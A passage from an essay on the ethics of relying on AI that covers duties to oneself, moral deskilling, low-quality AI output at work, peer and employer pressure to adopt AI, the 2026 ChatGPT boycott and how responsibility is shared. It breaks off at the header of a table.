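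"Humanity" here is Kant's term for the capacity to set and pursue one's own goals, which Aylsworth and Castro also call autonomy. To show that it has value, they adapt an argument from Christine Korsgaard. Someone who denies that this capacity matters will give reasons for her view, and giving reasons relies on that capacity. This proves less than they need, since people can rely on something without valuing it for its own sake, as when someone uses a pen to write an essay against pens. James Griffin's thought experiment is more persuasive. He imagines a kindly despot who would make all of a person's decisions and leave her happier, and says he would refuse. Many people would agree with him, but they may still be willing to hand over some decisions.

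Kant thought that people who neglect their talents fail to respect their own humanity, because they lose the means to pursue goals they may later choose. Aylsworth and Castro don't apply this to every talent. London taxi drivers take a test on 25,000 streets, but other drivers get around well with GPS, and people don't regret losing the ability to churn butter. On their account, people can leave routes, spelling and reminders to machines, but must keep the ability to judge which goals are worth having.

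The second premise addresses whether a single lapse matters. Aylsworth and Castro borrow an example from David Velleman. Someone who swims two mornings a week wakes up and doesn't feel like going. Missing one swim won't ruin her fitness, but if not feeling like it is a good enough reason to stay in bed, she was never committed to swimming. They call this the "if not now, when" test. A student can choose how and when to develop her autonomy, and she should get an extension if a relative dies. But if she skips a good assignment for no good reason, she hasn't really adopted the goal. She is at fault for that lack of commitment, however much or little the essay would have taught her.

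The third premise is the weakest. Aylsworth and Castro say that university students have just become adults, are choosing careers and values, and may never again have an expert comment on their reasoning. A student who writes about Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* might change how she lives. But they accept that discussions or oral exams could serve the same purpose, so a student who has spent a two-hour seminar arguing about Singer may already have had most of the benefit. They also limit the duty to well-designed assignments that a teacher reads carefully, and admit that many teachers cannot give careful feedback, so the duty is strong in a good course but weak or absent in one where nobody reads the essays.

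They advise students against even modest help, such as having ChatGPT rephrase a sentence or suggest an objection, because permitted uses give cover for forbidden ones and people deceive themselves about which is which. That is a good reason for a teacher to ban chatbots from some assignments, but a poor one for criticising a student who asks for one objection and then works out her own answer, since answering it is the practice that the duty requires. Vallier's *On the Noble Uses of AI* also argues that handing over mental work can strengthen a person's reasoning, depending on how she does it.

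### Emails, code and an adult's job

Aylsworth and Castro think using chatbots is sometimes acceptable. In one of their examples, someone uploads her boarding passes and hotel receipts from a conference, has ChatGPT write the summary that her university needs to reimburse the trip, and checks the summary for errors. She does nothing wrong, because she misses no chance to reflect on her values. The same is true of most routine emails.

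The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) describes writing an email to a colleague who has behaved hurtfully. The writer has to imagine how the colleague will take it and decide whether to retaliate or make peace. This is very close to the reflection that Aylsworth and Castro want students to practise, and adults may get few better opportunities for it.

The recipient of an apology also has a stake in how it was written. In *Losing Our Voice?*, Robbins and Blundell (2025) discuss three possible complaints about an apology written by a chatbot: the sender hid the use of AI, put in little effort, or wasn't committed to the relationship. They concede that nobody can say exactly how little effort is too little. A shy person who spends an hour with a chatbot looking for the right words may try harder than someone who dashes off two lines unaided. Sending words one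 doesn't mean is the more serious problem, and some of the Claude users in *Who's in Charge?* felt they had done so.

Aylsworth and Castro don't discuss code, but by their test most programming resembles finding a route, because the programmer has already chosen a goal and needs a way to reach it. A programmer deciding which borrowers a lending program should turn away is making a judgement about values, so she has more reason to think it through herself. Kant described a broader duty to develop "the capacity to realize all sorts of possible ends", which could well include programming. But a duty that broad makes it harder to explain why it doesn't also cover churning butter.

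The analyst's report takes judgement about shoe sales, not about how to live. She had also mastered the task before she delegated it, and Aylsworth and Castro worry less about experts than about learners. They say Magnus Carlsen could improve his chess by studying with AI because he had already learned to play. The analyst did not use AI to get better at reports, but their argument still hardly applies to her Monday reports. It would apply more clearly if she asked a chatbot whether to leave her job and followed its advice without weighing it. Asking for advice is harmless in itself, since people have always asked their friends.

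### Can a person release herself?

Some philosophers doubt that duties to oneself exist. If Anna promises to drive Ben to the airport, Ben can release her from the promise. If Anna owed a duty to herself, she could presumably release herself whenever she liked, and a duty that a person can cancel at will doesn't seem to be a duty. This is the paradox of self-release, which Marcus Singer set out in 1959. If he is right, a student who has ChatGPT write her essay may be foolish, but she doesn't wrong herself.

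Aylsworth and Castro cite Paul Schofield's reply that a young smoker harms the older person she will become, and that only that older person could release her. The young smoker can't release herself now, because she doesn't yet have the older person's point of view. By the same reasoning, a nineteen-year-old student can't give permission on behalf of the woman she will be at forty, who will have to make hard choices.

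The reply explains why people can't release themselves from the duty at will, but it also limits what the duty can require. The analyst's future self will lack the skill, but she will also have whatever the three free hours a week made possible, perhaps a promotion or a better relationship with her children. If those are worth more to her than the skill, it is hard to see how the younger analyst wronged her.

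Kantians can reply instead that consent doesn't cancel every duty. Enslaving someone is wrong even if he agrees to it. If nobody may waive the respect that humanity deserves, the student can't waive it in her own case either. This argument is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that nobody may waive this respect. Others can still tell the student that she will probably regret not learning to think through a hard question, but they can't call it a wrong.

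### Character and moral deskilling

Another argument concerns how delegating affects a person's character. In the Aristotelian tradition, virtues such as patience and fairness are like skills, which people acquire and keep by practising them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of such abilities through disuse. *The AI Bargain* (2026) explains her worry by comparing AI to GPS, which has weakened people's ability to navigate with a map. AI may similarly weaken their ability to deliberate. Someone who can't discuss why an algorithm refused her a loan is more likely to accept the refusal and get used to accepting such decisions.

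Habit is also central to The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced in February 2026. Brian Boyd, who wrote it with help from two other members, wants people to ask who they hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. In *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, a review for The Hastings Center, Nancy Berlinger, who commented on a draft of the document, says it goes on to consider what happens when people hand over memory, shared understanding, agency and love. She reports the council's concern that such conveniences make people less independent and less able to depend on one another, because other people are slower and more demanding than a chatbot. Her title refers to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's worry that people could get so used to imitations that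 a real flower would surprise them, as Berlinger says she is now surprised when the voice on a customer care line is human.

Like the duty to oneself, this case doesn't depend on what others do. A man who has a chatbot write all his difficult messages gets no practice at writing them, even if everyone else writes their own. He may not notice the loss. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, recalls Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people don't mind being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy was.

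So far, though, the case rests mostly on analogy. The experiments on students and programmers measured what they learned about a subject, not whether people who delegate moral judgements get worse at making them. Practice with a chatbot might even help, for instance if it asked the man how his colleague would feel about the message. The council also starts from beliefs that some readers will reject, including opposition to any ideology that aims to go beyond human nature. Berlinger points out that people and institutions don't always show the empathy that designers now build into AI.

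The argument is more convincing about habits of delegation than about single acts, because delegating one message barely changes a person's character. But even avoiding the habit may be demanding. Avigail Ferdman agrees that deskilling damages the capacities people need for practical reasoning, self-worth and mutual respect, but she thinks it unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" when AI is spreading so quickly all around them.

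### Who should make a life-changing decision?

A judge who lets an AI choose a prison sentence may be neglecting her own character, but the defendant has a more obvious complaint. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, by Susienka, argues that outsourcing such a decision risks degrading the dignity of both the judge and the defendant, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts would.

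Susienka's argument about the defendant relies on "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, she thinks respect requires a human being to endorse it for that particular person, knowing what it will mean for them. She calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks an AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and that a judge who merely reads out the AI's answer doesn't do it either.

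The judge loses something too. Susienka follows John Dewey, who held that people thrive partly by taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to the man in front of her may start to ask whether the law is right, and she has less occasion to ask if she only passes on results.

Susienka goes too far in one of her supporting claims, that AI judges people by statistics about others and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. A doctor who suspects appendicitis also relies on what similar symptoms meant in other patients, and is right to do so. Her main claim doesn't depend on this one, because it concerns who takes responsibility for the judgement and not how they reach it.

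The argument is also compatible with a lot of AI use. A doctor can take an AI's suggestion, make sure it fits the patient, and then explain and stand behind it. Susienka doubts that a human signature is enough, since people who supervise such systems are often reluctant to overrule them. A doctor who can't assess the suggestion can hardly give it a real endorsement, so the argument gives her an indirect reason to keep her skill.

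Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people from groups that have been treated unfairly in the past may prefer an AI judge. She defends a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to decide which. Few of the analyst's reports would qualify, but her manager's decision to close a shop and dismiss its staff might, if Susienka's reasoning extends from doctors and judges to employers.

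### Work that looks finished

At work, the people who rely on a report usually care more about its quality than about recognition. De Fine Licht's *AI Workslop* (2026) examines AI output that looks adequate but lacks the substance the task needs. The term "workslop", which comes from Niederhoffer and colleagues, describes the product rather than the worker's effort, so a conscientious employee with too little time can produce workslop as easily as a lazy one.

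Workslop appears to be common. De Fine Licht cites a representative survey of American full-time desk workers by Liebscher and colleagues, in which 52.5 percent admitted sending AI output they themselves thought careless, poor or useless. In the past month, 37.6 percent had received such work, and they estimated that they lost about 3.3 hours a month to it. These figures are self-reported, and recipients can't always tell workslop from ordinary bad work.

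De Fine Licht judges each case by the harm it does. The reason against sending workslop is stronger if the harm is severe, if the sender could easily have avoided it, and if it would not have happened anyway. He also holds that a reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than a reason to provide a benefit of the same size. In his example, a worker saves thirty minutes and a colleague loses an hour, which would count against delegating even without this principle. The principle matters more when the sender gains more than the other person loses. If delegating saved the analyst five hours but she and her colleague then lost two each, they would save an hour overall. The colleague would still have a complaint, because only the analyst would benefit.

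The table applies his three verdicts to the analyst.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | The burden on others is substantial, would not have arisen anyway, and the sender could have prevented it at reasonable cost | She has time to check the draft but sends it unread, and her colleague spends the afternoon correcting invented figures |
| **Permissible** | The harm is minor, or she could hardly avoid it, or the recipients have agreed to it | Her team treats AI drafts as rough starting points and everyone expects to fix them |
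| **Required** | It is the least harmful way to prevent something much worse, and doesn't put outsiders at grave risk | She is near collapse from overwork and can't refuse the task, and a rough draft would let her stop without wrecking the week's other work |

The third verdict is the most controversial, and de Fine Licht keeps it very narrow. Saving time or meeting ordinary targets is never enough to justify it. Harm to outsiders can also rule it out, since patients and clients haven't agreed to receive rough work and often can't bear the consequences. An exhausted doctor therefore has no duty to let AI write careless clinical notes, and a lawyer with a deadline may not file citations she hasn't checked.

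A person can do something wrong without deserving blame for it. De Fine Licht thinks that senders of workslop often have an excuse, such as reasonably believing the work was good. AI may also make the harm easier to overlook. In dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people were much more willing to have a machine cheat for them when they could give it a vague goal than when they had to tell it what to do. Someone who types "draft the report" is not trying to cheat, but she also leaves most of the content to the machine and may not feel responsible for its mistakes.

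This account runs into difficulty once the analyst depends on AI. In her first months she could have caught a wrong figure in ten minutes, so sending one would have been plainly wrong. After a year she can't catch it at all. Because the harm is now harder for her to avoid and she thinks the report is fine, the case against sending it and the case for blaming her are both weaker. But it would be odd if she could escape a duty to her colleague by becoming worse at her job. The better conclusion is that she had an earlier duty to her colleague to stay able to check what she sends, provided she could have seen that the ability was slipping. That gives her a reason to keep her skill that doesn't depend on Kant or on whether anyone can owe a duty to herself.

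### What a doctor owes her patients

The duty to stay able to check AI's work is stronger in medicine, because patients can rarely check it themselves. If using AI caused the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors there owed it to their patients to keep up their own skills, at least while they still did some examinations without AI.

But patients rely on doctors for a correct diagnosis, and AI may now be better at providing one. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a 2025 test on 304 interactive cases drawn from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which imitates a panel of doctors with different approaches to diagnosis, got 85 percent right. Twenty-one American and British doctors got 19.9 percent right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

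If those figures held in a clinic, a doctor who diagnosed a hundred such cases on her own to maintain her skill would leave about 65 more patients without a correct diagnosis than if she had accepted the AI's help. She would then be failing the patients her skill is meant to help.

The figures don't apply directly to everyday practice, because a medical journal chose the cases as challenges, and real patients may forget when the pain started or refuse a test. The doctors were also all generalists, who would often send such a patient to a specialist. They couldn't do that in the test, and The Stack points out that they had no search engines, colleagues or textbooks to consult. A fairer test would probably narrow the gap, but it might not close it.

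These scores also don't measure how well a doctor and the AI would do together. On a hundred cases like these, the AI would miss 15, so a doctor who checked its answers could fix at most 15 diagnoses, and she would add an error each time she overruled a correct one. Her skill helps these patients only if she can tell which answers to doubt. That may be a different ability from diagnosing unaided, and doctors may need to practise it separately.

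The two duties conflict less than they seem to, because a doctor can practise diagnosis without denying her patients the AI's help. She can write down her own diagnosis before she looks at the AI's, or work through old cases whose outcome she knows. Both take time, which a doctor with a full waiting room may not have.

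## Does pressure to use AI move responsibility from users to companies and governments?

A doctor with a full waiting room may agree that she should practise diagnosing without AI but have no time to do it. Other people would like to use AI less but fear falling behind colleagues or classmates who use it more. If these people have little choice, it seems harsh to hold them responsible for the result, and more natural to hold responsible the companies that sell AI, the employers who demand it and the governments that could regulate both. How much choice people have is partly an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from parents.

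### What parents will pay so that a child keeps up

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a $60, three-month subscription to the premium version of a leading AI model. The teenager could use it for schoolwork without restrictions. Each parent gave a separate answer for situations in which 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI.

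One participant in a hundred won a prize that depended on their answer. The researchers drew a random sum of money for each winner. A parent whose answer was higher than that sum got the subscription, and the other winners got the money. Anyone who exaggerated risked getting a subscription when they would rather have had the cash, so it was best to answer honestly.

In ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), parents offered to pay $1.83 more for each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of teenagers using AI. Their offers were over 60 percent, or about $11, higher in the scenario where 80 percent of teenagers used AI than in the one where 20 percent did. With an average offer of about $23, that implies a rise from roughly $17 to $28. Peer pressure therefore explains only part of the demand, because parents would pay a fair amount even if just one teenager in five used AI.

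All the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half also read that high-school students with access to GPT had scored nearly 20 percent lower on a later test without it, a finding from the maths experiment by Bastani and colleagues. This warning lowered parents' estimates of what AI does to students' skills by about 16 percentage points relative to the other group's. They still offered only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 57 percent of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

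Of the 993 parents, 458 wanted no student to use AI and yet let their own teenager use it at least occasionally. When the researchers asked why, the most common answer, given by a fifth of them, was about keeping up with others. Only 2 percent said the school required it. Many of the rest allowed AI only outside schoolwork, set limits on it, or said they couldn't control what their child did.

Follow-up experiments count against another explanation, that parents offer more because they take AI's popularity as a sign that it is good. Parents who learned that more teenagers used AI did not rate it as significantly better, and were no less likely to want a ban.

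The claim that warnings don't affect demand is less well supported. In a second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada, the researchers left out the sentence about AI's benefits. This time the warning cut the average offer by $4.22, nearly a fifth. It also weakened the influence of other families, since offers rose by $1.41 for every ten points instead of $2.09. Neither ECONtribute nor Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* mentions this result, so their readers may underestimate how much parents respond to evidence. But parents seldom hear about AI's risks without also hearing about its benefits, so the first experiment may be closer to real life.

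The size of the peer effect is uncertain too. The participants came from an online research platform, and a comprehension question screened out about half of those who took it. Each parent also saw all four scenarios, which may have suggested that the offers ought to rise. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt this because support for a ban didn't vary with the share of teenagers using AI, but in those tests each parent saw only one share.

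### Using a product one wishes did not exist

Several of the same researchers had already found a stronger version of this conflict in social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), more than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would want for going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They answered first for leaving on their own, then for leaving when other participating students at their university had also been offered money to leave, and finally for having every participant's account deactivated, including their own. The table gives the average payment users wanted. A negative number means they would pay to make it happen.

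| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaving alone** | $55 | $47 |
| **Leaving when others also leave** | $39 | $37 |
| **Having everyone leave together** | −$24 | −$6 |
| **Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave** | 60% | 46% |

When a student wants $55 to give up TikTok, part of that sum is compensation for being the one person who misses what everyone else is talking about. The student wouldn't need that part if TikTok disappeared for everyone, so $55 overstates the pleasure they get from it. Researchers call this a product market trap, in which people are better off using a product once it exists but would prefer that it didn't exist.

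The students were volunteers, and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the percentages may not hold for all users. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, users on average wanted to keep them, even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. A general dislike of technology therefore doesn't explain the earlier result.

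Someone trapped into using AI can consistently want it gone, just as a parent can pay for a tutor and wish that nobody's children had one. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes Cyrus Beschloss, head of the company Verb, who said that people who call themselves anti-AI are using it. This is supposed to expose them as hypocrites, but it doesn't if they use AI because they are trapped.

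Other parts of the comparison are weaker. AI is often useful even to someone who is the only person with access to it, which makes it more like a map than like Instagram. The analyst would have saved her three hours even if no other analyst had used AI. The parents in the AI study also answered only yes or no when asked about a ban, so their answers don't show how much they would give up to get one. A ban may also be harder to enforce. Students who leave TikTok together keep much of their social life, whereas a school that bans AI may leave its pupils competing for university places against pupils from schools that allow it.

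The parents' offers also suggest that pressure grows as AI spreads. In the earlier example of two analysts, each gained an hour by delegating, whatever the other did, but for the parents, the advantage of using AI was larger when more teenagers used it. A family gives up more by declining AI when four-fifths of the class uses it than when a fifth does, so the last people to start using AI generally have a better excuse than the first.

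### When an employer expects it

Employers may directly tell people to use AI. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that some companies now include AI in their year-end performance reviews. One of them, the cybersecurity company Mimecast, grades employees on AI but doesn't count time saved towards the grade. Tilo (2026) reports in *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work* that employers treat AI as part of their ordinary workforce strategy.

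Workers don't always know what their employer expects. *'It basically underlies everything we do in HR'* (Dobson, 2026) describes a report which found that half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical jobs never formally told their employees. An analyst at such a company might refuse to use AI without realising that she was risking her promotion.

*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel pushed to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. But in an essay for Tech Policy Press, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) cite a finding that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid being judged for it. Surveys that rely on workers' own accounts of their AI use could therefore be wrong in either direction.

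Gallup found that only about half of American employees use AI in their jobs, so most workers can still decline for now. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that avoiding AI completely is much harder because everyday services have it built in. But a bank's fraud filter, for example, doesn't weaken anyone's ability to write or reason. For dependence, the important question is whether a person can refuse to delegate the tasks she needs to practise. An employer who grades her on AI use makes refusing harder, but usually not impossible.

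Freese (2026), in *Dependency Is Power*, argues that the balance of responsibility between users and companies and governments changes once refusing to use AI becomes unrealistic. People care about who controls the electricity supply, what it costs and who can switch it off because everyone uses it. Nobody would answer a complaint about power cuts by telling households to choose their electricity more responsibly. Freese thinks advice to use AI responsibly will sound just as hollow if schools, employers and public offices all come to assume that everyone uses it. She treats this change as a matter of degree and still thinks personal choices matter.

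### How products encourage reliance

The way companies design AI products also influences how people use them. Maitra and colleagues mention chatbots that end an answer by suggesting what to ask next, which encourages people to continue. They add that chatbots sound confident even when they are wrong, while the reminder to check important information is in small print. The reminder leaves the checking to users, but the confident tone makes checking seem less necessary.

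Maitra and colleagues don't show that follow-up suggestions make anyone more dependent. Bastani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that design matters, because only the version of GPT-4 that gave full answers left students worse off. Even people who can change a setting often leave the choice to the company, as most instructors in the Maryland trial did.

A company can also attract users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green ones. The green bubbles may embarrass some teenagers into getting an iPhone, even though they don't make it a better phone. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), says the researchers' findings particularly support regulating features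 of this kind. An AI company could, for example, make shared documents awkward to edit for anyone who had turned the AI off, and the pressure would then clearly come from the company, not its users.

### The case against blaming users

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra and colleagues say they think the public already blames users too much. Their essay begins with Taylor Swift's fans, who criticised her for allegedly using AI in a music video. Maitra and colleagues see this as part of a wider habit of judging people's virtue by whether they use AI, and they raise three objections to it.

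The first objection to holding individuals responsible is that it misplaces the cause. Companies decide how large their models are, what safeguards they have and whether teenagers can use them. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that OpenAI wanted to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool", but the tool's risks depend heavily on OpenAI's own decisions. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff similarly argues that many harms of AI become visible only when we look at everyone's behaviour together, since each person's use may be sensible or simply fun. He concludes that the most important ethical decisions about AI are political ones, about what a society allows companies to build and sell.

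This argument is convincing about who can do the most to reduce the risk, but a harm can have more than one cause. The company made the tool that drafted the analyst's report, her manager came to expect the report in an hour, and she stopped reading the drafts. She might have kept her skill if any one of these had not happened. Mühlhoff himself warns against excusing people who benefit from a harmful structure on the grounds that each contributes only a little. He has the powerful in mind, but ordinary users can also benefit from such a structure.

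The second complaint is that blaming users is unfair. It makes little sense to urge people to use willpower against products that companies design to overcome it, or to shame workers for using tools their employers promote. The complaint is strongest for children. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers have free access to AI companion apps that need to carry a reminder that the AI isn't a real person. The complaint is weaker for professionals who know the risk and have time to deal with it. Maitra and colleagues accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases an AI had made up.

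Their third complaint is that moralising about users draws attention away from politics. They argue that public attention is limited, and that debating who should feel guilty for using a chatbot takes up time that could go to laws and company conduct. They borrow an example from Matej Cíbik, who holds that campaigners against slavery achieved more by calling for the abolition of slavery than by calling for the freeing of slaves, because the call for abolition directed attention to the law rather than to individual owners. Unlike the other two complaints, this one is a prediction about how people behave, so researchers can test it.

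### Does personal responsibility crowd out politics?

Climate change is the usual precedent. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and offered an online calculator so people could work out their own. Critics have since accused the company of drawing attention away from the oil it sold. Maitra and colleagues mention that Greta Thunberg was criticized for using plastic bottles, though her habits have no bearing on whether governments should cut emissions. Both cases show attempts to make a political problem personal, but they don't show that such attempts make the public care less about policy.

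Some experiments on climate policy suggest that individual efforts and mild policies can weaken support for stronger government action. In surveys in Japan, Seth Werfel (2017) asked randomly chosen respondents to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely than others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, apparently because their own efforts made government action seem less necessary. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild measure would achieve.

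Other researchers have found little or no crowding out. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber (2021) concluded that getting people to focus on their own green behaviour rarely reduces their support for climate policy and can sometimes increase it. People who cut down on flying may come to see themselves as people who care about the climate, and vote accordingly.

The results can be reconciled, because people seem to lose interest in rules when they believe that personal effort is already solving the problem, but not when they see it as one small part of a solution. A campaign that told workers to protect their skills by writing one email a day without AI might therefore weaken support for regulation if it implied that this was enough. It probably wouldn't if it told them that the habit would help them but do little for their profession.

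The experiment with parents slightly supports this view. Parents who read that AI could harm students' learning became more likely to want a ban, even though the warning concerned the kind of decision they made at home. The experiment wasn't a direct test, because nobody asked parents to limit AI use or praised them for doing so. A better test would ask randomly chosen parents to list what they already do to limit their children's use of AI, then compare their support for school rules with that of parents who made no list.

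According to Maitra and colleagues, empirical studies of climate debates show that personal and political accounts are often mutually exclusive. The experiments don't support so strong a claim. One account can crowd out the other, but how people present personal responsibility seems to matter more than whether they mention it.

### What holding back might achieve

Defenders of personal restraint think it can help bring about political change. The simplest version of their argument is about money. Common Dreams quotes Simon Goddek, a scientist who cancelled his ChatGPT subscription and explained, "Companies understand one language: MONEY." But a company can't learn from a cancellation alone why the customer left, and if the customer moves to a competitor, the cancellation isn't evidence about dependence on AI.

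One person's restraint can also make it easier for others to hold back. If parents offer to pay more for AI when more teenagers use it, then each teenager who stops very slightly reduces the pressure on the rest. Parents who agreed on restraint would do better than parents who acted alone, and a class of thirty is small enough to make such an agreement possible. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend coordinated decisions of this kind, such as a school adopting AI tools that guide pupils instead of giving them answers.

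Finally, using AI less could build support for regulating it. People who can still do their jobs without AI have less to lose from a law that limits it, and those who have organised to use it less may be more willing to campaign for such a law. But support for regulation could also be the cause rather than the result, since people who already want regulation are probably more likely to limit their own use.

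A New York Times advice columnist, quoted by the design agency Big Medium, told a reader who found AI immoral that refusing to use it wouldn't make much difference to the companies. The columnist suggested that he use AI in limited and deliberate ways and put his outrage into organised politics. The political advice is good, but it doesn't give him a reason to use AI. A person can belong to a labour group and still write her own reports, which won't take much time away from the group unless they are very long.

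### The boycott of ChatGPT

In 2026 many people acted together against OpenAI. At the end of February, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said contained similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel ChatGPT in protest. Its organisers also objected to political donations, including $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to a group supporting Donald Trump.

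Users reacted immediately by uninstalling ChatGPT. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks apps, found that American uninstalls rose by 295 percent in a single day on 28 February and averaged about three times the previous month's daily rate over the four days to 3 March.

It is harder to say how many people stopped using ChatGPT for good. The campaign's own totals measure different things.

| Report | Number | What it counts |
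|---|---|---|
| Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* | Over 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up on the campaign's website |
| The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* | Over 2.5 million | Pledges, social media shares and app usage data |
| Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) | 700,000 | People who, by June, had pledged to cancel |

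None of these figures is a count of cancelled subscriptions, and even the highest is less than 0.3 percent of the more than 900 million users ChatGPT had at the time. The boycott may have slowed ChatGPT's growth but didn't stop it. Altman has since claimed 1.2 billion weekly users.

OpenAI's conduct changed a little. Within days, Altman said the company was working with the Pentagon to add clarifications to the contract. He also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services under the existing deal, and that serving them would require a change to the contract, as reported in The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*. OpenAI kept the deal. The boycott came with heavy public criticism, which might have led OpenAI to make the same clarifications without the boycott.

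The clearest effect was on a competitor, Claude, which overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store during the boycott (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). So users can reward a company for refusing a contract, and other companies may notice. But many users seem to have replaced one chatbot with another, which does nothing for their skills. According to the campaign site Resist and Unsubscribe, QuitGPT's organisers say that the most effective boycotts in history were narrow and easy. Leaving ChatGPT is easy largely because other chatbots do the same work. A boycott aimed at dependence would require people to do that work themselves, which is much harder.

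In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls for something broader, arguing that the leading AI companies are taking dangerous risks without public consent and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for dealing with those risks. His reasons have little to do with skills, but people who followed his advice would get more practice at working without AI. A boycott would also demand far more of them than switching apps, and a worker whose employer grades her on AI use might not be able to join.

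The events of 2026 therefore support a modest version of the case for restraint. Organised users can embarrass a company and move business to its rivals within days, at least when they have a specific complaint. There is no sign yet that they can make companies design products that leave people less dependent.

### Blame, reasons and public debate

People who say responsibility lies with companies may mean that users aren't to blame, that users have no reason to limit their use of AI, or that public debate shouldn't be mainly about users. Each of these could be true without the others.

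Pressure mainly affects how much we blame people. A mother who pays for an AI subscription because her son's classmates all have one acts out of concern for him, in a situation she didn't create. Few people would blame her much, even if the subscription turned out to harm his learning. They might blame her more if she had known about the harm and could have easily avoided it, for instance by choosing a version that gives hints instead of answers.

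Pressure to use AI makes restraint harder and can outweigh a mother's reason to limit her son's use, but it doesn't remove that reason. If he lets AI solve his maths problems, he will probably learn less maths however many of his classmates do the same. Their AI use may force her to accept some of that loss, but she could still ask him to attempt each problem before turning to AI, which would hardly put him at a disadvantage.

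What the public should discuss is a separate question from who is to blame. Drivers are to blame for speeding, but a town that wants fewer deaths may do better to narrow its roads than to lecture its drivers. Similarly, newspapers and parliaments might achieve more by concentrating on product design and employers' demands, even if some users behave badly. This argument applies only to public attention, not to what parents tell their children in private.

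The critics mostly limit themselves to the claims about blame and public debate. Maitra and colleagues say they value people's refusal and restraint but don't think anyone should expect either. Mühlhoff wants users to become aware of their habits' collective effect and thinks that people can be responsible for things they don't fully control.

The analyst's manager may insist that she use AI, but he is unlikely to insist that she send its drafts unread. If he only wants to see that she uses it, she could write the report herself and have the AI look for mistakes. If he also wants the report within an hour, she may not have time to write it herself, and he is then mostly responsible for what happens to her skill.

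## How should the responsibility be shared, and what can one user reasonably do?

Even if the analyst's manager bears most of the responsibility for her skill, the analyst can still do a little herself. The retailer could also change its deadlines, and the company that made the AI could change the product. The five principles that Persson and Hedlund borrow from climate ethics can help divide responsibility for dependence among these four.

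### Five ways to divide a task

Under the effectiveness principle, whoever can achieve the most should do the most. Persson and Hedlund expect this to place responsibility mainly on large companies and rich governments, but they don't settle whether leaving individuals out altogether would be more effective. They add that a division of responsibility won't work if the people who have to live with it find it grossly unfair.

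Equality can mean that everyone carries the same share of responsibility, which is not achievable while people's money, knowledge and power differ so much. It can also mean that society divides responsibility in whatever way spreads AI's risks and benefits most evenly, which probably means involving groups who now have little say.

Desert usually concerns the past, as when the person who made a mess has to clean it up. Persson and Hedlund are interested in the future, so they apply it to people who are now creating risks or possible benefits.

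Persson and Hedlund use "need" to mean vulnerability to AI's effects. In climate debates, people often cite need to excuse poor countries from paying. Persson and Hedlund are wary of excusing people vulnerable to AI, because others could use the excuse to deny them a say.

Ability limits all the other principles, since nobody can have a duty to do what she can't. But abilities can grow, so if there is a good reason for someone to carry more responsibility, she may have a duty to learn how, and others may have a duty to help her.

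The table applies the principles to dependence, using the second meaning of equality.

| | Student | Senior professional | Employer | AI company |
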